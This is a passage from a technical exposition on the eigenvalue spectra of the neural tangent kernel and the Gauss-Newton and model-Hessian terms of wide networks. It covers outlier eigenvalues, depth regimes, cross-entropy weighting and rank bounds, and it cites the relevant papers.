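The limit theorem in *Neural Tangent Kernel* gives the kernel layer by layer. Let $\Sigma^{(l)}(x,x')$ be the covariance, over random weights, between the signals that a neuron in layer $l$ receives for the inputs $x$ and $x'$. In the first layer it is $x^\top x'/n_0+\beta^2$, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs. For later layers, let $(z,z')$ be a Gaussian pair with mean zero and the covariances from layer $l$. Then

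$$\Sigma^{(l+1)}=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)\,\sigma(z')]+\beta^2,\qquad \dot\Sigma^{(l+1)}=\mathbb E[\dot\sigma(z)\,\dot\sigma(z')],$$

where $\dot\sigma$ is the derivative of the activation function. The kernel starts from $\Theta^{(1)}=\Sigma^{(1)}$ and follows

$$\Theta^{(l+1)}=\Theta^{(l)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(l+1)}+\Sigma^{(l+1)}.$$

The last layer's parameters contribute the term $\Sigma^{(l+1)}$, and the parameters of all earlier layers contribute the product. For the linear network in the last section, both covariances are $x^2$ and the derivative is 1, so the kernel is $2x^2$, matching the direct calculation.

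A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases also has a simple formula. If both inputs have squared length $n_0$ and the angle between them is $\varphi$, the two Gaussian averages work out to

$$\Theta_\infty=\frac{\sin\varphi+2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

This is 1 for identical inputs, 0.159 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

Because the kernel has a fixed limit, the eigenvalues of $G$ stop depending on the width $n$ once the network is wide. The derivative of the output with respect to a weight between two hidden layers is of order $1/n$, and there are $n^2$ such weights, so the squared length of the output's gradient stays of order 1.

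Jacot and colleagues state the result through the moments of $G$, the traces of its powers. For squared error,

$$\mathrm{Tr}(G^k)\;\to\;\frac{K}{M^k}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\tilde\Theta^k\big),$$

where $\tilde\Theta$ is the $M\times M$ matrix of limiting kernel values $\Theta_\infty(x_i,x_j)$. The trace of $G$ itself is $K$ times the average of the diagonal entries, and the sum of its squared eigenvalues is $K$ times the average of all the squared entries. Their proof keeps $M$ fixed and takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. It also requires an activation function with four bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU, although the limit theorem for the kernel includes it.

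The trace alone limits how many eigenvalues can be large. No eigenvalue of $G$ is negative, so for any $c > 0$, at most $\mathrm{Tr}(G)/c$ of them can be $c$ or more. In the ReLU example the trace is $K$, so at most $100K$ eigenvalues can reach 0.01, regardless of the network's width or the number of examples.

Experiments support the limit at moderate widths. Dyer and Gur-Ari measured the average kernel in networks with three hidden layers of 128 to 8,192 neurons, using 1,000 random draws at each width. They fitted a power law in the width and found an exponent of 0.00 for linear, ReLU and tanh networks. Single draws vary more in narrow networks. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), which studies networks fitted to the distribution of momentum inside the proton, reports only a few non-negligible kernel eigenvalues at initialisation. Their relative sizes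 did not depend on the size of the network, and they varied less between draws in wider networks.

### Why one eigenvalue is so large

Suppose every diagonal entry of the $M\times M$ kernel matrix is $a$ and every other entry is $b$. A vector with equal entries is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a+(M-1)b$. Vectors whose entries sum to zero have eigenvalue $a-b$, and $M-1$ of these are linearly independent.

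For the ReLU network with 1,000 mutually perpendicular inputs, $a=1$ and $b=0.159$. After division by $M$, $G$ has one eigenvalue of 0.160 and 999 of 0.00084. The largest is about 190 times the others, even though the inputs are perpendicular. This large eigenvalue arises because ReLU activations are never negative. Any two inputs activate some of the same neurons, so a change in the output weights of those neurons moves both outputs in the same direction.

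The spectrum is similar for real data. *Neural Tangent Kernel* reports that the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, computed with a network of width 10,000, are 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are the kernel principal components of the data. Each assigns a number to every training example, and a step along the matching eigenvector of $G$ changes the outputs in proportion to these numbers. The leading component is almost constant, so a step along its matching eigenvector changes the output for every digit by nearly the same amount. The next two components distinguish between digits. Raising the bias constant $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1.0 made the gap below the largest eigenvalue about ten times as wide.

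Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, turned this into a general result. For inputs of length 1, they wrote the limiting kernel as

$$\Theta_\infty(x,x')=\sum_{p\ge0}\kappa_p\,(x^\top x')^p,\qquad \kappa_p\ge0.$$

The constant term adds $\kappa_0$ to every entry of the kernel matrix and so contributes an eigenvalue $\kappa_0M$. The other terms cannot lower the top eigenvalue, because none of their matrices has a negative eigenvalue. As the trace is $M\sum_p\kappa_p$, the largest eigenvalue makes up at least the fraction $\kappa_0/\sum_p\kappa_p$ of it. Murray and colleagues computed the shares of the first terms for networks with one hidden layer, with a bias that brings the signal variance up to 1:

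| Activation | Constant term | Constant and linear terms |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 43.9% | 77.3% |
| Tanh | 41.4% | 91.5% |
| Sigmoid | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Without a bias, the constant term's share is zero for tanh and 15.9% for the ReLU, the value of $b$ in the example above. The linear term is proportional to the matrix of inner products between the inputs, so the eigenvalues below the largest tend to follow the principal components of the data. Murray and colleagues also showed that the kernel's effective rank (its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue) is at most a constant times the effective rank of the inputs.

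### One copy for each output

With $K$ outputs, each of these eigenvalues appears $K$ times in the infinite-width limit. The output weights of different outputs are independent, so the neurons' contributions to the inner product of two outputs' gradients have random signs and average to zero. The full kernel matrix is then block diagonal, with $K$ identical blocks, one per output. At finite width the average is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the $K$ copies of each eigenvalue differ slightly.

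Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, showed that the eigenvectors of the $K$ largest eigenvalues lie in the space spanned by the gradients of the $K$ outputs, averaged over the training examples. They tested this on 100 random tanh networks, each with layers of 200 neurons, ten outputs and 100 training examples. The eigenvalues formed two separate groups, and the upper group disappeared when they removed the ten largest eigenvalues from each network.

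### The same result under the usual parameterisation

*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, seems to contradict the claim that these eigenvalues do not depend on width. They found that the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for squared error, which equals $G$, grows in proportion to the width and that the mean eigenvalue shrinks as $1/n$.

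Their inputs are independent Gaussian vectors, so every pair of examples is statistically alike, and for each output the kernel matrix has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. With the usual parameterisation, these values are $a=\alpha\kappa_1n$ and $b=\alpha\kappa_2n$. Here $\alpha n^2$ is approximately the number of parameters, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ depend on the depth, the activation function and the variances of the weights and biases, but not on $n$. (The number of inputs grows with the width in their theory.) The formula for the largest eigenvalue, divided by $M$, then gives

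$$\lambda_{\max}=\alpha n\Big(\frac{M-1}{M}\kappa_2+\frac1M\kappa_1\Big).$$

The trace of $G$ is $Ka$. Dividing it by the number of parameters gives the mean eigenvalue, $K\kappa_1/n$. The mean of the squared eigenvalues follows in the same way:

$$\frac1P\,\mathrm{Tr}(G^2)=\alpha K\Big(\frac{M-1}{M}\kappa_2^2+\frac1M\kappa_1^2\Big).$$

The difference is one of scale, because the kernel parameterisation makes the Hessian entries for the weights, and therefore the eigenvalues of $G$, smaller by a factor of order $n$. Karakida and colleagues make this comparison in the 2019 paper and add that $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ change slightly, because the biases contribute as much as the weights under the kernel parameterisation but negligibly under the usual one.

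| Growth with width $n$ | Usual parameterisation | Kernel parameterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | $n^2$ | $n^2$ |
| Largest eigenvalue of $G$ | $n$ | constant |
| Trace of $G$ | $n$ | constant |
| Frobenius norm of $G$ | $n$ | constant |
| Mean eigenvalue | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ |
| Mean squared eigenvalue | constant | $1/n^2$ |

The mean eigenvalue is small mostly because of the rank bound. It is an average over about $n^2$ eigenvalues, nearly all of which are zero when the number of examples is fixed.

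The 2018 derivation treats the weights that carry signals forward as independent of those that carry derivatives backward, although they are the same weights. Jacot and colleagues obtained the moments without this assumption. More importantly, Karakida and colleagues note that with an odd activation function such as tanh and no biases, $\kappa_2$ is zero and the leading part of the formula for the largest eigenvalue vanishes. For the inputs Karakida and colleagues consider, the kernel matrix is then close to a multiple of the identity, and no eigenvalue is much larger than the rest.

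The outliers also depend on the number of training examples, $M$. If $M$ grows in proportion to $n$, the $K$ outliers remain separate from the other eigenvalues. Under the usual parameterisation, the outliers are of order $n$, and the 2019 paper bounds the next eigenvalue by order $\sqrt n$. *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* (2025) considers a network with one hidden layer and far more data, with $M$ growing in proportion to the input dimension times the width. The number of outliers then grows without limit, roughly as $\sqrt M$.

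### How depth and activation change the kernel

Each layer of a network changes how similar two inputs look to the next layer, and over many layers this effect accumulates. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019), in *Order and Chaos*, scale the activation function so that signals have variance 1 in every layer, and multiply the weights by $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ to make room for the biases. If the signals for two inputs have correlation $\rho$ in one layer, their correlation in the next is

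$$\beta^2+(1-\beta^2)\,\mathbb E[\sigma(z)\,\sigma(z')],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are Gaussians with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The slope of this function at $\rho=1$ is

$$r=(1-\beta^2)\,\mathbb E\big[\dot\sigma(z)^2\big].$$

For a smooth activation function, a correlation of $1-\varepsilon$ therefore becomes about $1-r\varepsilon$ one layer later. In the ordered regime, where $r<1$, small differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer, and the kernel, scaled to have ones on its diagonal, approaches 1 for every pair of inputs. In the chaotic regime, where $r>1$, small differences grow, and the scaled kernel approaches 0 for every pair of inputs that are neither equal nor opposite. Jacot and colleagues prove that the scaled kernel converges exponentially fast with depth in both regimes.

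Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the eigenvalues in both regimes and on the boundary between them. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to a typical remaining eigenvalue, for one output.

| Regime | Kernel matrix in a very deep network | Ratio of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
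| Ordered, $r<1$ | all entries nearly equal | grows exponentially with depth |
| Boundary, $r=1$, smooth activation | off-diagonal entries 1/3 of the diagonal | $(M+2)/2$ |
| Boundary, $r=1$, ReLU | off-diagonal entries 1/4 of the diagonal | $(M+3)/3$ |
| Chaotic, $r>1$ | nearly a multiple of the identity | 1 |

With 1,000 examples, the two boundary ratios are 501 and about 334. A network on the boundary therefore still has one dominant eigenvalue per output, which makes up about a third of that output's share of the trace for a smooth activation and a quarter for the ReLU. Xiao and colleagues checked the smooth case by computing exact kernels for 12 and 20 examples, and the ratios approached 7 and 11 as predicted. The table assumes the data stay fixed while the depth grows. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), which uses the same limiting matrix for the ReLU, notes that a larger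 dataset with the same input dimension inevitably contains points that are closer together. For such pairs, the kernel needs more layers to come near its limit.

For the ReLU, scaled to $\sqrt2\max(0,z)$, the average of the squared derivative is exactly 1, so $r=1-\beta^2$. Any bias puts the network in the ordered regime, but $\beta=0.1$ gives $r=0.99$, so close to the boundary that the kernel takes a hundred or more layers to approach its limit.

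Subtracting the ReLU's average output has a much larger effect. For a standard Gaussian input, $\max(0,z)$ has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Shifting and rescaling this output to mean 0 and variance 1 raises the average squared derivative to $0.5/0.341\approx1.47$, so $r$ exceeds 1 for any $\beta$ below about 0.56. *Order and Chaos* proves that layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's activations for each input, has the same effect in a wide network if it comes after the activation function, and no effect if it comes before.

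Batch normalisation centres each neuron's activations over the training examples, so it acts directly on the constant component. The quantity $\mathbf 1^\top\tilde\Theta\mathbf 1/M$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of $M$ ones, measures how strongly the kernel responds to a constant shift of the outputs. Deep in the ordered regime it grows in proportion to $M$. Jacot and colleagues show that a single batch normalisation after the last hidden layer reduces it to $\beta^2$. The ratio of large to small eigenvalues limits how fast gradient descent can fit the data.

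### Cross-entropy weights each example

For any other loss, $G=\frac1M J^\top AJ$, where $A$ is the block-diagonal matrix with blocks $A_i$. By the same argument, the non-zero eigenvalues of $G$ are those of $A^{1/2}\Theta A^{1/2}$ divided by $M$. The factors of $A^{1/2}$ weight each example in the kernel matrix by the curvature of its own loss.

With two classes and a single output $Y$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-yY})$ for a label $y=\pm1$. Differentiating twice gives the weight

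$$\frac{e^{Y}}{(1+e^{Y})^2}=\frac{1}{2+e^{Y}+e^{-Y}},$$

whichever label is correct. It is at most $1/4$, at $Y=0$, where the network gives both classes equal probability, and it approaches zero as the prediction becomes more confident. Jacot and colleagues print a 1 in place of the 2, which would make the maximum $1/3$. This is a slip, since differentiating the gradient in their own appendix gives the formula above. Their version overstates the weight by a third at $Y=0$ and by about 12% at $Y=2$, but their general formula for the moments of $G$ is unaffected.

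The weights make the spectrum of $G$ random even in an infinitely wide network. The kernel has a fixed limit, but the weights depend on the outputs, which remain random at initialisation. If $Y$ is Gaussian with variance 1, the average weight is about 0.21, so the eigenvalues are roughly a fifth of those for squared error.

For the softmax with $K$ classes, $A_i=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Its eigenvalues are at most $1/2$. One of them is always zero, so the rank of $G$ is at most $M(K-1)$ instead of $MK$.

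The zero eigenvalue also affects the number of outliers. Suppose again that the kernel is $a$ on the diagonal and $b$ elsewhere. With many examples, the outliers of $G$ are close to $b$ times the non-zero eigenvalues of the average of the $A_i$, and this average has at most $K-1$ non-zero eigenvalues. Karakida and colleagues (2019) count $K$ outliers for the softmax, which is one too many when $M$ is large.

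The outliers are also no longer equal. With three classes, both outliers are $0.33b$ if the probabilities are $1/3$ each, but they are $0.41b$ and $0.13b$ if the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every example. Karakida and colleagues saw this spread in random tanh networks with ten classes and layers of 1,000 neurons, where the largest eigenvalues were widely scattered instead of forming a single group. The measurements that *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2026) reviews suggest that the number of outliers is comparable to the number of classes in practical classifiers too.

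## The model-curvature term: why its eigenvalues shrink with width

The large eigenvalues of $G$ keep their size as a network gets wider because the squared length of the output's gradient sums contributions from every neuron. The output's second derivatives do not add up in this way, so its strongest curvature is only about as large as the influence of a single neuron, which shrinks as one over the square root of the width. This scaling holds for most standard networks, but it fails if the output is nonlinear or if even one layer is narrow.

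### One hidden layer with fixed output weights

The argument is simplest for a network that trains only its hidden weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, start from

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\sigma(w_ix),$$

with a scalar input $x$, output weights $v_i$ fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and hidden weights $w_i$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. No term of the sum contains two different hidden weights, so the model Hessian is diagonal, with entries

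$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,v_i\,\sigma''(w_ix)\,x^2.$$

The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its entries. The operator norm is therefore a maximum over neurons, whereas the squared length of the gradient is an average over them:

$$\|\nabla^2 f\|_{\mathrm{op}}=\frac{x^2}{\sqrt n}\max_i|\sigma''(w_ix)|,\qquad \|\nabla f\|^2=\frac{x^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(w_ix)^2.$$

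For $\tanh$, the second derivative never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value, and in a wide network some neuron comes close to this limit. With $x=1$, the typical values are:

| Width $n$ | Length of the gradient | Frobenius norm of the model Hessian | Operator norm of the model Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.0077 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.00077 |

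### Why spreading a step over many neurons does not help

Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the influence of each neuron on the output. Write $\alpha_i=\sigma(w_ix)$ for the activation of neuron $i$. Its influence is the derivative $\partial f/\partial\alpha_i=v_i/\sqrt n$. Now change the hidden weights by a step of length 1 with components $s_i$. To first order the output changes by

$$\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha_i}\,\sigma'(w_ix)\,x\,s_i,$$

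and the curvature along the step is

$$\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha_i}\,\sigma''(w_ix)\,x^2\,s_i^2.$$

A step that changes only one neuron's weight has a first-order effect of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the step changes every weight by $\pm1/\sqrt n$, with the signs chosen so that all the effects add up, the first-order change in the output is $n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$, which is of order 1 and so $\sqrt n$ times as large.

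The curvature contains the squares $s_i^2$, which add up to 1 however the step is divided among the neurons. It therefore cannot exceed the largest influence times $x^2\max|\sigma''|$. A step on one neuron has curvature of order $1/\sqrt n$, and a step spread evenly over all $n$ neurons has curvature of order at most $n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\frac1n=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$.

In short, the operator norm of the model Hessian follows the largest influence, $1/\sqrt n$, while the length of the gradient follows the square root of the sum of squared influences, which is 1 at every width. (In one of their formulas for this step, Liu and colleagues print $\sigma'$ where $\sigma''$ is correct. The slip does not change the scaling, because both derivatives are bounded for the activation functions they consider.)

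### Training both layers

If the output weights are also parameters, the model Hessian gains the mixed derivatives $\partial^2f/\partial v_i\,\partial w_i=\sigma'(w_ix)\,x/\sqrt n$. These pair only weights of the same neuron, so the matrix splits into one block per neuron:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\begin{pmatrix}0&\sigma'(w_ix)\,x\\ \sigma'(w_ix)\,x&v_i\,\sigma''(w_ix)\,x^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Riedl and colleagues use this structure for a network with $d$ inputs and a bias on each neuron, where each block has $d+2$ rows. The operator norm of a block-diagonal matrix is the largest operator norm among its blocks, so here it is at most a constant times the factor in front of the sum.

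The constant depends on a bound for the output weights, which Riedl and colleagues draw from a distribution with a limited range. Gaussian weights have no such limit, but the largest of 10,000 standard Gaussian weights is typically about 4 in absolute value, and the largest of a million is about 5. With Gaussian output weights, the bound therefore gains a factor that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of $n$.

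The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU, but a similar bound holds wherever a ReLU network is twice differentiable. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) considers a network with a scalar input between $-x_{\max}$ and $x_{\max}$ and no width factor in front of the sum. The operator norm of the model Hessian is then at most $2\max(x_{\max},1)$ for any number of neurons. The proof again uses the fact that a step of length 1 is divided among the neurons. Multiplying the output by $1/\sqrt n$, as in the kernel parameterisation, multiplies the bound by the same factor.

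The bound without a width factor also shows that the model Hessian need not shrink in absolute terms under the usual parameterisation, although it does shrink relative to $G$. Liu and colleagues compare the two parameterisations for weights that all have variance $1/n$. The tangent kernel is then of order $n$ and the model Hessian of order $\sqrt n$, so their ratio is the same in both parameterisations. Most programs, however, give the first layer a variance that depends on the number of inputs. With one hidden layer, the model Hessian is then of order 1 and the kernel still of order $n$, so the ratio is even smaller.

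### Deep networks

In a deeper network the model Hessian is no longer block-diagonal by neuron, because the output contains products of weights from different neurons, but each neuron's influence still shrinks with width. A neuron in the first of two hidden layers affects the output through all $n$ neurons of the next layer. Each of these routes contains two factors of $1/\sqrt n$, so its strength is of order $1/n$. The routes have random signs, so their sum is about $\sqrt n\times\frac1n=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$.

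Liu and colleagues prove an inequality that holds for any weights:

$$\|\nabla^2f\|_{\mathrm{op}}\le C_1\,Q_2\,Q_\infty+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt n}\,Q_1.$$

Here $Q_\infty$ is the largest influence of any hidden neuron on the output. $Q_1$ measures how strongly a layer's activations respond to its own weights. $Q_2$ measures the layers' second derivatives by adding up, for given steps of length 1, the absolute curvature of all the neurons in a layer. The last term comes from the output weights. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ can grow exponentially with depth, so the inequality is useful for networks of fixed depth.

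For random weights, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ stay of order 1, and $Q_\infty$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms. The model Hessian therefore has an operator norm of order $1/\sqrt n$, again up to logarithms. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The output is a single number and a linear function of the last hidden layer. For $K$ outputs, one can apply the theorem to each of them.
- The activation function is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives, like $\tanh$ or the sigmoid.
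- The weights start as standard Gaussians in the kernel parameterisation.

The result holds with high probability over the random draw. If the hidden layers have different widths, $n$ is the smallest width. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to convolutional networks, whose width is the number of channels. A convolution combines all channels but only a few neighbouring positions, and the size of the image adds only constant factors. The same bound holds for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input.

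The bound also holds everywhere within a fixed distance of the initial weights. This matters because the distance the weights move in training does not shrink to zero as width grows. To remove a residual $r$ on one example, they must move at least $|r|$ divided by the largest gradient length along the way. With a residual of 1 and gradient lengths of at most 1.41, that is at least 0.71 at any width. Each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt n$, but Liu and colleagues point out that this cannot explain why wide networks are nearly linear in their parameters. The second-order change in the output depends on the Euclidean length of the whole step, which does not shrink.

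### From the model Hessian to S

For squared error, $S$ is the average of $r_i\nabla^2f(x_i)$ over the examples. If every model Hessian has an operator norm of at most $c/\sqrt n$, then

$$\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}\le\frac1M\sum_i|r_i|\,\|\nabla^2f(x_i)\|_{\mathrm{op}}\le\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_i r_i^2}=\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2L(\theta)}.$$

Riedl and colleagues prove this form of the bound for one hidden layer. Residuals are of order 1 at initialisation, so $S$ is also of order $1/\sqrt n$. For the $\tanh$ network in the table, $\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}\le0.0077$ at $n=10{,}000$ if the root-mean-square residual is 1 and the inputs lie between $-1$ and 1.

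For cross-entropy, the absolute entries of the output gradient $p-y$ sum to at most 2, so $S$ is at most twice as large as the largest model Hessian, however wrong the predictions are.

### What the moments of S reveal

An operator norm alone does not determine how many eigenvalues a matrix has. For this, one needs the sums of powers of the eigenvalues, which Jacot and colleagues calculated in their paper on the Hessian. For squared error and one output, the first two are

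$$\mathrm{Tr}(S)=\frac1M\sum_i r_i\,t(x_i),\qquad \mathrm{Tr}(S^2)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}r_i\,r_j\,\Upsilon(x_i,x_j),$$

where $t(x)$ is the trace of the model Hessian and $\Upsilon(x,x')$ is the trace of the product $\nabla^2f(x)\,\nabla^2f(x')$.

As the width grows, $\Upsilon$ approaches a non-random limit, much like the tangent kernel. The trace $t(x)$ stays random, and at initialisation it and the output $f(x)$ approach a pair of correlated Gaussians. Both $\mathrm{Tr}(S)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)$ are therefore finite in the limit but depend on the draw of the weights, while $\mathrm{Tr}(S^k)$ tends to zero for every $k \geq 3$.

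For one hidden layer with a scalar input and no biases, the limit of $\Upsilon$ is short enough to write out:

$$\Upsilon_\infty(x,x')=x^2x'^2\,\mathbb E[\sigma''(wx)\,\sigma''(wx')]+2xx'\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(wx)\,\sigma'(wx')].$$

The first term comes from the diagonal entries and the second from the entries that pair a hidden weight with an output weight. For a linear network with $x=x'$, their sum is $2x^2$, so $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)=2r^2x^2$ for a single example, as in the exact calculation above. For $\tanh$ with $x=x'=1$, the sum is $0.30+0.93=1.23$.

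$\mathrm{Tr}(S^4)$ is the sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvalues of $S$, so it is at least the fourth power of the operator norm. As $\mathrm{Tr}(S^4)$ vanishes, so does the operator norm. If no eigenvalue exceeds $s$ in absolute value, each contributes at most $s^2$ to $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)$, so at least $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)/s^2$ eigenvalues are non-zero. This number grows without limit as $s$ shrinks.

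The limits do not show how fast this happens, but the bound of Liu and colleagues implies that, with $s$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the number of non-zero eigenvalues grows at least in proportion to $n$, up to logarithmic factors.

Jacot and colleagues compared their formulas with averages over 250 random networks. Each network had two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons, and the data were 256 images of digits scaled down to 14 by 14 pixels. The first four moments of $H$ matched the predictions, and $S$ affected only the first two.

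### Positive and negative eigenvalues

$S$ has both positive and negative eigenvalues. With one hidden layer, each block above has determinant $-\sigma'(w_ix)^2x^2/n$, which is negative unless the neuron has zero slope. A block with a negative determinant has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. In a $\tanh$ network with a single training example, exactly half of the $2n$ eigenvalues of $S$ are therefore negative if the input and the residual are not zero.

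The two eigenvalues of a block are equal in size only if $\sigma''(w_ix)=0$. For a ReLU network this holds except at the kinks, where a neuron's input is exactly zero. If we ignore the kinks, every nonzero entry of $S$ pairs a hidden weight with an output weight. Reversing the sign of the output-weight part of an eigenvector then gives another eigenvector with the opposite eigenvalue. The spectrum is therefore symmetric about zero and the trace is zero, even with several examples. Jacot and colleagues note that earlier studies of shallow ReLU networks obtained this symmetry by setting the second derivative to zero.

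Ignoring the kinks gives the correct Hessian at a random point, since a neuron's input is almost never exactly zero. But it works poorly for a smoothed ReLU with a very sharp bend. If the bend has width $\varepsilon$, about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the neurons have inputs within it, and their second derivatives are of order $1/\varepsilon$. The average of $\sigma''^2$ is then of order $1/\varepsilon$, so the sum of squared eigenvalues grows as the bend gets sharper.

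In deeper ReLU networks, the trace of $S$ is still zero, as Dyer and Gur-Ari note, but the spectrum need not be symmetric. For example, in a chain of three positive weights with input 1, all neurons are active, so the output is $f=abc$. At $a=b=c=1$, the model Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 2, $-1$ and $-1$.

With a smooth activation function, even the average trace is usually not zero. For one hidden layer without biases it is

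$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Tr}(S)]=\frac1M\sum_i x_i^2\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(wx_i)\,\sigma''(wx_i)\big].$$

The targets drop out of the average trace because every term of $t(x)$ contains an output weight with mean zero. The output $f(x)$ contains the same weights, so its correlation with $t(x)$ remains. A smooth ReLU is positive and bends upwards, so its average trace is positive. For $\tanh$, the product $\sigma\sigma''$ is never positive, and the average trace is $-0.28$ at $x=1$. Jacot and colleagues likewise found that the trace is positive for a smooth ReLU, and that it may be negative for the arctangent and for a smooth ReLU shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

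This asymmetry is small compared with the total magnitude of the eigenvalues. In a $\tanh$ network with $n=10{,}000$, $x=1$ and a residual of 1, the absolute values of the eigenvalues sum to more than 120, while the eigenvalues themselves typically sum to less than 1.

### Is the scale in deep networks 1/n or 1/√n?

Dyer and Gur-Ari derive a different scale for the eigenvalues in deep networks. They too find that $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)$ stays of order 1, and infer that the eigenvalues scale as one over the square root of the dimension of $S$. With one hidden layer the dimension is of order $n$, which gives $1/\sqrt n$. With more hidden layers it is of order $n^2$, so they conclude that all Hessian eigenvalues except the largest shrink as $1/n$.

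This inference assumes that the sum of squares is spread evenly over all $n^2$ directions. Jacot and colleagues prove that it cannot be when the number of examples is fixed, because the rank of $S$ is too low. In a network with $h$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each,

$$\mathrm{rank}(S)\le 2hnMK.$$

The proof is by counting. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is a constant times the activation of the neuron the weight leaves, times the derivative of the output with respect to the signal into the neuron it enters. For a given input, the whole gradient therefore depends on the parameters only through two numbers per hidden neuron, or $2hn$ numbers in total. The model Hessian is the derivative of this gradient with respect to the parameters, so its rank is at most $2hn$. $S$ is a weighted sum of $MK$ such matrices.

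A small example shows the size of the discrepancy. Take a linear network with two hidden layers, a scalar input and one output,

$$f=\frac xn\,v^\top Wu,$$

where $u$ and $v$ have $n$ weights each and $W$ has $n^2$. Choose a neuron $j$ in the first hidden layer. Change its input weight $u_j$ by $1/\sqrt2$, and change the $n$ weights that leave it by a vector of length $1/\sqrt2$ in the direction of $v$. This is a step of length 1. For positive $x$, the curvature of $f$ along it is $x|v|/n$, which is about $x/\sqrt n$.

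There is one such step for each of the $n$ neurons. The steps are perpendicular, and the mixed second derivative along any two of them is zero, so the model Hessian has at least $n$ eigenvalues of about $x/\sqrt n$ or more. Reversing the change in $u_j$ shows that it also has at least $n$ eigenvalues of about $-x/\sqrt n$ or less. At $n=1{,}000$ and $x=1$, $x/\sqrt n$ is about 0.032, whereas $1/n$ is 0.001.

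The sum of squared eigenvalues of this model Hessian is about $6x^2$. The root mean square depends on what one averages over:

| Average over | Number of eigenvalues at $n=1{,}000$ | Root mean square for $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 1,002,000 | 0.0024 |
| Directions allowed by the rank bound | 4,000 | 0.039 |

The rate $1/n$ is correct for the first average, which includes about a million zeros. The non-zero eigenvalues are of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same as with one hidden layer.

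The experiments of Dyer and Gur-Ari are consistent with this. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they measured the root-mean-square eigenvalue of $S$ and found that it fell as $1/\sqrt n$. For two hidden layers, they measured the gap between the largest eigenvalue of $H$ and that of the tangent kernel, which shrank as $1/n$. This gap can shrink faster than the eigenvalues of $S$. In the exactly solvable network with one hidden layer, the gap also shrinks as $1/n$, while the eigenvalues of $S$ shrink as $1/\sqrt n$.

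The rank bound grows with the number of examples, and it no longer restricts anything once it exceeds the number of parameters. For two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, this happens at about 250 examples. In some networks, other arguments can bound the rank instead. For example, in a ReLU network with two hidden layers, $S$ is zero in the block for the $n^2$ weights between them. Every non-zero entry is then in a row or a column that belongs to one of the remaining weights, so the rank is at most twice the number of those weights. With $d$ inputs, $K$ outputs and no biases, this bound is $2(d+K)n$ for any number of examples.

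For deep linear networks, Singh and colleagues prove that the rank of the Hessian grows with the sum of the layer widths, not the sum of their squares. Adding examples cannot raise the rank beyond a fixed limit. For a network with one hidden layer, ten inputs and ten outputs, and 10,000 examples, the rank of $S$ is at most $20n$, compared with $200{,}000n$ under the general bound.

Singh and colleagues also computed the numerical rank for ReLU and $\tanh$ networks and found that the linear formulas described it well. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to convolutional networks, where the rank again grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. No proof of this kind exists for smooth nonlinear networks with more examples than neurons. The largest eigenvalues of $S$ are still at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, up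 to logarithmic factors, but many others could be smaller.

### A nonlinear output

All of these bounds assume that the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Suppose that a network applies one more nonlinear function $\phi$ to its output and returns $\phi(f)$. By the chain rule, the new model Hessian is

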